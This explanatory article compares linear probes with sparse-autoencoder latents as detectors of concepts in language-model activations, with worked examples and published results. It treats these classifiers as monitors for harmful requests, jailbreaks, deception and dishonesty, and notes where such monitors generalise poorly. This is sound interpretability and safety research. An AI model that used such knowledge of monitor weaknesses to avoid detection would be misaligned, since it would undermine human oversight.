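# When sparse autoencoder features and linear probes disagree about the same concept

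## Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods for finding which concepts a language model represents internally. A concept here is any property of a text, or of the model's own state, that people can label, such as whether the text is in French, the request is harmful, or the answer is a lie. A linear probe learns to detect a concept from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions from unlabelled text, and a researcher then searches them for one that matches the concept. The two methods often disagree, and the probe does better on many classification tasks.

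Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both analyze a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in much of this research, has 42 layers and activations of roughly 3,500 numbers. A person can rarely interpret any one of these numbers alone. Both methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) points to several lines of evidence that this holds for a significant fraction of what activations contain.

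### Training a probe

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), runs the model on all of them and stores one activation h per prompt. Logistic regression then looks for a vector of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b. The score of a prompt and the probability that it is harmful are

s = w·h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

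Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising the training examples.

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and it computes h = (2, 1, −1) for the prompt "Explain how to open my neighbour's front door without the key". If the trained probe has w = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −1.5, then s = 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe flags the prompt.

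Researchers choose which layer and token to read, and in practice they try several. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, settled on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because ordinary probes did best there. They read the last token of each prompt, by which point the model has processed everything the label depends on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also chose layer 20, in the chat-tuned version of the same model. They found that taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, and that using only the token that closes the user's turn worked almost as well. They guess that the model gathers what it has computed about a prompt's harmfulness at that token. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token; *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares it with other methods.

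An even simpler way to get a direction is to average the harmful activations and subtract the average of the harmless ones. If the harmful average in the toy model is (1.5, 0.8, −0.7) and the harmless average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the difference in class means is (1.2, 0.4, −0.8). Measured from the midpoint between the averages, the lock prompt scores 2.04 along this direction, well on the harmful side. Unlike logistic regression, this method ignores how the numbers vary together within each class, so it can give a rather different direction from the same data.

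### Superposition, and a dictionary learned without labels

A probe covers only the concept in its labels. Finding everything a model represents, including concepts nobody thought to label, requires another method, and the main obstacle is superposition. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes superposition as the hypothesis that models encode more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart. These three directions interfere with one another, so when the first concept is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

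If so, the right tool is one that explains each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list. It works in three steps. An encoder computes one value for each entry on the list, a sparsity rule sets most of these values to zero, and a decoder adds up what is left to rebuild the activation:

z = rule(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

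Each entry in z is a latent. Most early papers call it a feature, but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from any conceptual features the model itself may have. This distinction matters for the disputes below. Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of W_enc, which determines whether it fires, and a decoder direction, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ. Lieberum and colleagues initialize each pair to be parallel, but the two directions can diverge during training. The decoder directions together form the dictionary.

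Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and, for most designs, a penalty λ times some measure of how many latents are active. The two aims conflict, since more active latents make for a better copy. Three sparsity rules are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. The penalty is the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer; Anthropic, where they worked, reported more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.
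- TopK keeps the K largest values and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. The rule goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-4 with 16 million latents.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is a plain count of active latents (an L0 penalty).

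The toy model shows why the rule matters. Its dictionary has five latents for a three-dimensional activation. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and all biases are zero. The names are also invented.

| Latent | Direction | Value before the rule | ReLU | TopK, K = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locks and doors | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
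| 2. Theft and break-ins | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3. Gardening | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Cooking | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Dates | (0, 0, 1) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt has nothing to do with gardening, but latent 3, the gardening latent, gets a positive value mostly because its direction overlaps with that of latent 2, an effect of superposition. With TopK or JumpReLU, the decoder reconstructs (2, 0.84, −1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. With ReLU, the gardening latent stays on and the error is 0.72. Lowering every bias by 1.1 would turn it off, but would also shrink the two correct latents to 0.9 and 0.3 and make the reconstruction far worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for JumpReLU, because a separate threshold controls whether a latent is active without distorting how strongly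 it activates.

Real dictionaries are much larger and take much more compute to train than a probe. The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents, and each was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3. Training a probe takes a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts and an ordinary regression.

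### How a latent gets its name

Training gives a latent a number and two directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what it represents. The usual procedure is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and describe what they share. A language model now writes most of the descriptions. In the version that Smith and colleagues outline, the describing model sees the top passages, some passages from each lower band of activation, and some random ones on which the latent doesn't fire. To test the description it writes, the describing model uses it to predict how strongly the latent fires on new passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

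These names can be too broad or wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well, although it also covers many sentences on which the unit doesn't fire. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A name like "deception latent" is therefore a hypothesis, usually based on a few dozen passages.

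### Matching latents to a labelled concept

To compare a dictionary with a probe, a researcher needs a classifier that uses latents. An SAE probe is a linear classifier that sees only k selected latents, and the standard recipe has three steps. Run the labelled training prompts through the model and the encoder. For each latent i, compute

dᵢ = | mean of zᵢ over positive prompts − mean of zᵢ over negative prompts |

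and keep the k latents with the largest dᵢ. Then fit a logistic regression on those k values. Kantamneni and colleagues use k = 16 when they want a probe that a person can read and k = 128 when they want performance. With k = 1 the result is a single-latent probe, which is the closest match to the claim that one latent "is" the concept.

In the toy model, suppose the theft latent averages 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones, a difference of 0.8. The cooking latent averages 0.05 and 0.4, a difference of 0.35, and the other three latents have smaller differences. The locks latent is the most active on our prompt, but it isn't selected because most questions about locks are harmless. With k = 1, the regression might learn s = 2z₂ − 1.5, which gives the prompt a score of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79, so the dictionary agrees with the probe. With k = 2, the regression adds the cooking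 latent with a negative weight. The rule ranks latents by absolute difference, so it can also select ones that are more active on harmless prompts.

Before the sparsity rule is applied, a latent's value is the dot product of its encoder direction and h, plus a constant, which is the same form as the probe's score. At k = 1, the main difference between the two methods is therefore that the probe learns its direction from labels, while the autoencoder learns its direction by reconstructing activations.

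Selecting latents by mean difference compares raw sizes, so it can rank a poor classifier above a perfect one. A latent that fires at 50 on 55% of the positives and 50% of the negatives has a difference of 2.5, which beats the 2.0 of a latent that fires at 2 on every positive and no negative. Gao and colleagues instead fit a separate one-variable regression to every latent and keep the best. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by the mutual information between firing and label, which ignores size. Smith and colleagues tried both the mean difference and a regression that drives most weights to zero, and got similar results. Mean difference remains common, for instance in *AbsTopK* (2025), which averages latents over all tokens first. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that published studies differ in pooling,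 choice of latents, classifier and baseline, so favourable and unfavourable results need not contradict each other.

### Scoring the classifiers

Most of these comparisons use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. However, a monitor with an excellent AUC can still raise too many false alarms if its operator sets the threshold badly.

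A high AUC on prompts like those in training is weak evidence that a classifier detects the concept, because it may instead detect something that accompanies the concept in that dataset. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses data that differs from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues translated prompts into other languages or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Smith and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless requests from one pair of datasets and tested on others. They also added jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data to some harmful requests. To catch classifiers that react to alarming words, they turned other requests into innocuous tasks, such as listing synonyms for the words of a harmful text.

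### The original hope

Researchers hoped that SAE probes would beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. They had little reason to expect this on familiar data, where the linear probe has the advantage of learning directly from the labels. A probe with 3,500 weights can generally separate 1,024 training examples perfectly, even with random labels, unless the penalty on its weights prevents it, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in the dataset. A classifier on a few latents has much less capacity to do so. If the model itself also computes with those latents, they should represent the concept and little else, and the classifier should keep working when surface features of the text change. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent would be a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. Kantamneni and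 colleagues expected a similar benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. But Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had already cautioned in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that many of the theorised benefits of dictionary learning features remained unrealised.

The hope assumes that latents match the model's own units and that a classifier restricted to a few such units generalises better. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind work and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, held that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better in the tests on unfamiliar data. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed, questioning the second claim. He argued that even a flawless dictionary, with every latent clear and nothing missing, might not yield sparse probes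 that generalise substantially better than ordinary ones. If Marks is right, an SAE probe's failure on unfamiliar data is only weak evidence about the dictionary's quality.

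## Four kinds of disagreement

A latent and a probe for the same concept can disagree in four ways, and Nanda and Marks were arguing about only one of them, accuracy. We can define all four by running a probe and a latent (or an SAE probe on several latents) on the same test activations.

- They differ in accuracy if one has a higher AUC than the other.
- They differ in verdicts if, once a researcher has set a threshold for each, one flags an example that the other lets through.
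- They differ in direction if the vectors behind them have a low cosine similarity. The cosine of u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- They differ in steering effect if adding one vector to the model's activations, or removing its direction from them, changes the output in a way that the other vector does not match at any strength.

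None of these differences implies another, so a researcher who has measured one still has to measure the rest.

### Accuracy and verdicts

Suppose a probe and an SAE probe each classify 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and each is right on 900. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 prompts. If they make no mistakes in common, they disagree on 200 and agree on 800. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 820, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The difference matters when running both as monitors, because two monitors that miss different harmful prompts can catch more together than either does alone.

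Raw agreement looks misleadingly high when the concept is rare. If two monitors each flag a random 1% of prompts, they agree on 98% of them, almost all of which neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the two classifiers flagged prompts at their observed rates but independently of each other. The two random monitors have a kappa of 0. In the balanced example, if each classifier flags 500 prompts, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is 0.6 for 800 agreements, 0.64 for 820 and 1 for 1,000.

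Classifiers with unrelated mistakes still get a kappa of 0.64, because both match the true label most of the time. To check whether they share mistakes, a researcher can apply the same formula to "right or wrong" instead of "harmful or harmless". Then p_e is 0.82, and kappa is −0.11, 0 and 1 in the three cases.

Classifiers can also differ in AUC and give identical verdicts. Say a probe scores two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, while a latent scores the harmful ones 0.7 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 both flag the same two prompts, but the probe's AUC is 0.75 and the latent's is 0.5. (The plain share of correct verdicts is less forgiving: a classifier that is right on 900 prompts must differ from one that is right on 850 on at least 50 of them.)

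Thresholds alone can cause disagreement. Two classifiers with the same direction but different thresholds have the same AUC and give different verdicts, so a fair comparison of verdicts sets both to flag the same share of prompts. A latent's sparsity rule acts as another threshold, and prompts below it tie at zero. Suppose a probe ranks every prompt correctly and a latent has the same encoder direction, but half the harmful prompts and all the harmless ones fall below the latent's threshold. The probe's AUC is then 1 and the latent's is 0.75, even though the cosine between their directions is 1.

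### Filters and patterns

Comparing directions is harder, because a probe's weights are not the direction in which the model writes the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same problem in brain recordings, using two measurement channels. One picks up the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who took these weights to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both channels carry it.

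In another of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class (correlation with the label 0.04) twice the weight of the informative channel (correlation 0.83). The uninformative channel gets this weight because it helps cancel noise, which raises the correlation to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and also suppress everything else, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these purposes it serves. For one filter w, the conversion is

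a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where a is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. In words, the pattern is the covariance of each number in the activation with the probe's score, divided by the variance of that score. Going the other way, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹a.

The filter and the pattern are parallel if the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and vary equally. Haufe and colleagues say that uncorrelated channels hardly ever occur in real neuroimaging data. Uncorrelated activations seem no more likely in a language model, where superposition makes directions overlap. Converting the filter to a pattern also can't repair a bad probe. If the probe has learned to detect alarming words, the formula returns the pattern for alarming words.

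The difference in class means is already a pattern, because it is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the 0/1 label, whereas logistic regression returns a filter. These are the two simplest ways to get a concept direction from labelled data, and papers often call both results "the direction".

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has just two numbers and the model builds it as

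h = c·f + n·g, with f = (1, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6).

Here c is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, with equal numbers of each. The variable n measures something else, such as the prompt's formality, and follows a standard normal distribution independent of c. Written out, h = (c + 0.8n, 0.6n).

The probe w = (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to g, so its score is 0.6c whatever n is, and it recovers c perfectly. But its cosine with f, the direction in which the model writes harmfulness, is only 0.6. Projecting onto f gives c + 0.8n, which also depends on formality. The difference between the scores along f of a random harmful example and a random harmless one has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8√2 ≈ 1.13, so the AUC is Φ(1/1.13) ≈ 0.81, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

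The covariance formula recovers the direction of f from the probe. The matrix Σ has rows (0.89, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), so Σw = (0.15, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, 0.09, gives a = (1.67, 0), which is parallel to f.

Steering reverses the ranking of the two directions. Adding f raises c by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding w, which equals 1.67f − 1.33g, raises c by 1.67 but also makes the prompt much less formal. Removing a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it. Removing f leaves (0, 0.6n), which doesn't depend on c. Removing w leaves (n + 0.8c)·g, from which a new probe can still read c with an AUC of 0.71.

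| | f (pattern) | w (filter) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for reading c | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Correct verdicts at the best threshold | 73% | 100% |
| Effect of adding the vector once | c up 1, n unchanged | c up 1.67, n down 1.33 |
| Best AUC for c after removing the direction | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Small changes to the example show other cases where agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee agreement of another. If the model's later layers use c but not n, adding 1.67f has the same effect on the output as adding w, although the two differ in accuracy and direction. If every activation has a third number that is always zero, the probes (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 5) give identical scores on every example but have a cosine of about 0.2. Two latents can share an encoder direction, and so agree on every verdict, while their decoder directions differ and steer the model differently. Even vectors with a cosine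 of 0.99 can have different effects if the model is very sensitive to the small difference between them.

Real activations usually show a milder version of the accuracy gap. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared logistic regression with the difference in class means on 17 concepts in six models. The mean AUC was 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.965 for the difference in means, with a median gap of 0.008. But in the 22 of 102 cases where the difference in means scored below 0.95, logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average. Those cases cluster on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization, so reading along a pattern does worst on some of the concepts that matter most for safety.

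### Measuring and intervening

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch drew a similar distinction for language models in 2023. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they separate the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a steering vector can modify it. They then show that a suitable inner product, which they call the causal inner product, unifies the two. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, credits this inner product with giving probing and steering directions a clear causal interpretation.

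An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product u·v is one such rule, and u·Mv is another for any suitable matrix M. In the two-dimensional example, setting M = Σ⁻¹ makes f and g perpendicular, although their ordinary cosine is 0.8. Multiplying f by M gives (4, −5.33), which is parallel to w, so the filter and the pattern represent the same direction under this inner product.

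Park, Choe and Veitch work at the last step of the model, where it compares a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map that shifts the token vectors by a constant and multiplies them by an invertible matrix A, and multiplies the text vectors by the inverse transpose of A. For any choice of A, the model's predicted probabilities stay the same but the angles among the token vectors generally change, so the model's output alone can't determine which angles are right. The extra requirement is causal selectivity, meaning that moving along one attribute's direction must leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged.

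Most probes and autoencoders read middle layers, where this last-step construction does not directly apply. The covariance formula is a practical substitute, but it depends on the dataset. If the harmful prompts in the example were one unit more formal on average, the difference in class means would be f + g = (1.8, 0.6), and steering with it would also change formality.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that probes and steering vectors transform differently when the coordinates of the activations change. If the new coordinates are h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same readings. They prove that no nonzero conversion from probes to steering vectors stays consistent under every such change, so any conversion needs extra structure such as an inner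 product.

In the example, doubling the second number in every activation leaves f at (1, 0) and changes w to (0.6, −0.4). The probe's readings stay the same, but its cosine with f rises from 0.6 to 0.83. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on the units of the activations.

Steering by adding a vector and steering by removing it test somewhat different claims, and a single study can use both. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known paper on refusal that added a difference-in-means vector to the activations at full length and, separately, normalised it and projected it out. Both interventions worked, and the paper presented both as evidence for one refusal direction. Neither step is a mistake, but the vector's length matters only when it is added.

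### Which comparisons are fair

The same change of coordinates shows how to compare a probe with a latent. Yao and colleagues work out that a latent's decoder direction transforms like a steering vector and its encoder direction like a probe. A fair comparison therefore matches the decoder with a pattern (a difference in class means, or a probe converted with the covariance formula) and the encoder with a filter (raw probe weights).

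Mixing them up can make a probe and a latent appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the two-dimensional example has learned a latent whose output is exactly c, with encoder direction (1, −1.33) and decoder direction (1, 0). The probe and the latent then classify every example the same way. Comparing the probe's weights with the decoder gives a cosine of only 0.6, which makes the latent look loosely related to the concept, while both fair comparisons give 1.

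A low cosine between a filter and an encoder is still hard to interpret, as the probes with the always-zero third number show. It is safer to correlate the two scores over a test set. For linear scores the correlation is

w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)),

which is a cosine with Σ as the inner product, and no change of coordinates affects it. Between the perfect probe and the reading along f, it is 0.53.

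The two directions should also come from the same layer. Henry tracked difference-in-means directions through 29 models. Over the range of layers where a concept forms, its direction at the start had a mean cosine of only 0.285 with its direction at the end. In seven of the models, separate estimates at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97. Henry cautions that this comparison is somewhat unfair because the 0.97 comes from layers where the signal is strongest, but the gap is very large.

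Disagreement can also depend on the contrast behind each direction. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) argues that a single label does not determine a direction. For example, a vector for "calm" measured against the average of many other emotions mostly follows a general axis of positive and negative feeling, and only partly the contrast between calm and anxious. A latent labeled "deception" has no stated opposite, so its cosine with a deception probe depends partly on which negative examples the probe's author chose.

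### Measured cosines

Classification accuracy stabilizes long before directions do. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, and took the difference in mean activations for each pair. The table gives the range across three model families. Each cosine compares vectors from separate samples of stories.

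| Stories per side | Median AUC | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With 500 stories per side, the cosine reached 0.994–0.995. Changing which language model wrote the stories had little effect on accuracy (median AUC at least 0.993), but the directions from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87. Two estimates of the same concept can therefore be quite different even when neither comes from an autoencoder.

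In some settings, directions that differ more also differ more in accuracy. Henry compared the difference in means with the main axis of variation in the differences between paired examples. The two directions had almost the same AUC where their cosine similarity was at least 0.99. Where it was below 0.90, the main axis had an AUC 0.139 lower on average.

Henry compared difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts with the latents of the Gemma Scope autoencoders. The best-matching latent had a cosine between 0.51 and 0.84, depending on the concept. By chance, the best of 16,000 random vectors in this model's roughly 2,300 dimensions would reach less than 0.1. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions, so the fair baseline is probably higher. A researcher could measure it by shuffling the labels and searching for the best latent again.

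The result comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, and Henry presents it as a consistency check rather than independent evidence. Gemma 2 2B is also an awkward choice because directions estimated from two halves of each concept's examples agreed at only 0.76, compared with 0.966 to 0.975 in seven other models. Henry attributes this to Gemma 2 spreading each concept over many more axes. Removing the estimated direction from Gemma 2 2B hardly changed how well a probe could read the concept (AUC 0.948 before and 0.95 after). In GPT-2, the same step cut the AUC from 0.995 to 0.64.

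Human raters judged only about 63% of the labeled deception pairs valid, because many of the negative examples expressed the opposite of deception instead of just lacking it.

Noise can't explain the whole gap between these cosines and 1. Henry models the agreement between two independent directions, each estimated from n pairs of examples, as 1/(1 + k/n). An agreement of 0.76 from 125 pairs implies a k of about 40. Under this model, the cosine between a direction estimated from all 250 pairs and the true direction would be about 0.93, and somewhat lower for the hardest concepts. The lower cosines in the 0.51 to 0.84 range must therefore have another cause.

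Several latents may share the concept. Henry expects a concept direction to be a weighted sum of active latents. If it were an equal sum of m perpendicular latents, its cosine with each would be 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two latents and 0.5 for four. The reported range would therefore fit concepts spread over roughly one to four latents, but it would fit equally well if each best match were a single latent for a related but different concept. Cosines can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing classifiers can help. If several latents share the concept, an SAE probe that uses a handful of them should do much better than a single-latent probe.

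## Measured gaps in classification

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a handful of latents detected harmful requests much better than a single latent did. Part of this improvement disappeared on prompts unlike those in training.

### Harmful requests

The DeepMind team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The OOD prompts came from three other sources, including a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic.

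The team trained the classifiers on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. Where similar jailbreaks differed in strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The innocuous requests used to disguise harmful text also changed, from counting its words in training to repeating it in capitals in the test. A prompt kept its harmful label even if the jailbreak got past the model's refusal, so the label reflected the user's intent rather than the model's response.

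An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts.

Single latents did much worse than the linear probe, and the best one in the original Gemma Scope autoencoder could not fit the training set. With five or more latents (the team's summary gives a number nearer 20), an SAE probe nearly matched the linear probe on prompts like those it was trained on. On out-of-distribution prompts, the SAE probe did distinctly worse while the linear probe's performance barely dropped, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

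They also tested the dictionary as a whole, by training a linear probe on the rebuilt activation ĥ instead of the original h. Its score is

w·ĥ + b = (W_decᵀw)·z + constant,

so it is a linear classifier on all the latents at once, with weights that depend on the decoder. Using too few latents therefore can't explain any loss. With the original autoencoder, this probe's AUC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the OOD prompts. In the OOD test, the share of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order would rise from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

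The team suspected that the autoencoder had been trained on the wrong data. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than on the model's own conversations. The team tried fine-tuning existing autoencoders on conversations and training new ones from scratch, and both helped about equally. The best single latent improved a lot and came close to the linear probe in some cases, and the whole-dictionary loss on out-of-distribution prompts fell from 0.048 to 0.039. Overall, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Reinitialising some of the latents first, or adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, made no significant difference.

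The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could at best tie with it. The team had also used latents to find and remove formatting cues in the training data, which presumably helped the linear probe to generalise. Neither point explains why the SAE probes did worse, but a harder task would have been a better test of whether they can outperform the linear probe.

According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour in early 2025, and linear probes again outperformed them.

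### A larger sample of tasks

Two tasks might happen to suit linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, including some they expected to be hard, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples, with at least 100 in each. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model.

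The "quiver of arrows" test measures whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has good methods. The researcher starts with five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, she picks the method with the highest validation AUC and records its test AUC. She then repeats this with SAE probes added to the five methods and compares the two test AUCs.

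When a researcher chooses between probes by validation AUC, adding an SAE probe to the options can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. The researcher switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 in test AUC. Choosing on validation data also prevents a common mistake, which is to train probes on dozens of autoencoders and report whichever does best on the test data. That probe will sometimes beat the baseline by luck.

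With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the researcher would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average test AUC would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the problem harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: 20 training-set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024.
- Class imbalance: positives made up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
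- Covariate shift: OOD test prompts, on eight datasets.

In the first two settings, the study used the quiver. Adding SAE probes to it brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class ratio, even though the researcher often picked them, on up to 40 datasets. In the other two settings, validation data is a poor guide to test performance, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both. There were exceptions, such as a latent that outperformed logistic regression on sentences with wrong grammar labels.

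SAE probes improved as k grew and when the autoencoder let more latents fire on each token, but the width of the dictionary made little difference. The settings that make a dictionary easiest to read therefore tend to produce worse classifiers. Pruning latents sometimes helped under covariate shift. On two datasets, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents, as ranked by a language model, raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost to the shift.

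Better autoencoders might close the gap, but progress through 2024 was slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the ReLU autoencoders of October 2023 to the Matryoshka design of December 2024. Probes using 16 latents improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A developer monitoring for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples and only a few bad ones. Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim studied this case in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, to detect spam in Gemma 2 9B and dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B.

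With one to ten positive examples, training on every available negative (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The average AUC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit was close to zero. These averages measure the value of extra negatives and provide little evidence about whether a dictionary helps.

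The two methods did perform differently with synthetic data. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a language model to write additional spam, multiplying the positive examples by up to 20. SAE probes kept improving at the highest multiples, whereas linear probes levelled off. A sparse probe might be less prone to learning the language model's style, which would fit the original hope for SAE probes. But spam is an easy concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on it does not guarantee success on novel, complex misalignment.

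### Which tokens each classifier reads

In the first prominent result on this question, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2024 that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues, who got different results, suggest that the difference may be due to chance, since the Anthropic team used a single dataset, or to how the classifiers combined tokens.

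The Anthropic classifier took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, so it could pick up evidence anywhere in the text. The baseline took the maximum of each number in the raw activations in the same way. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage because the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything.

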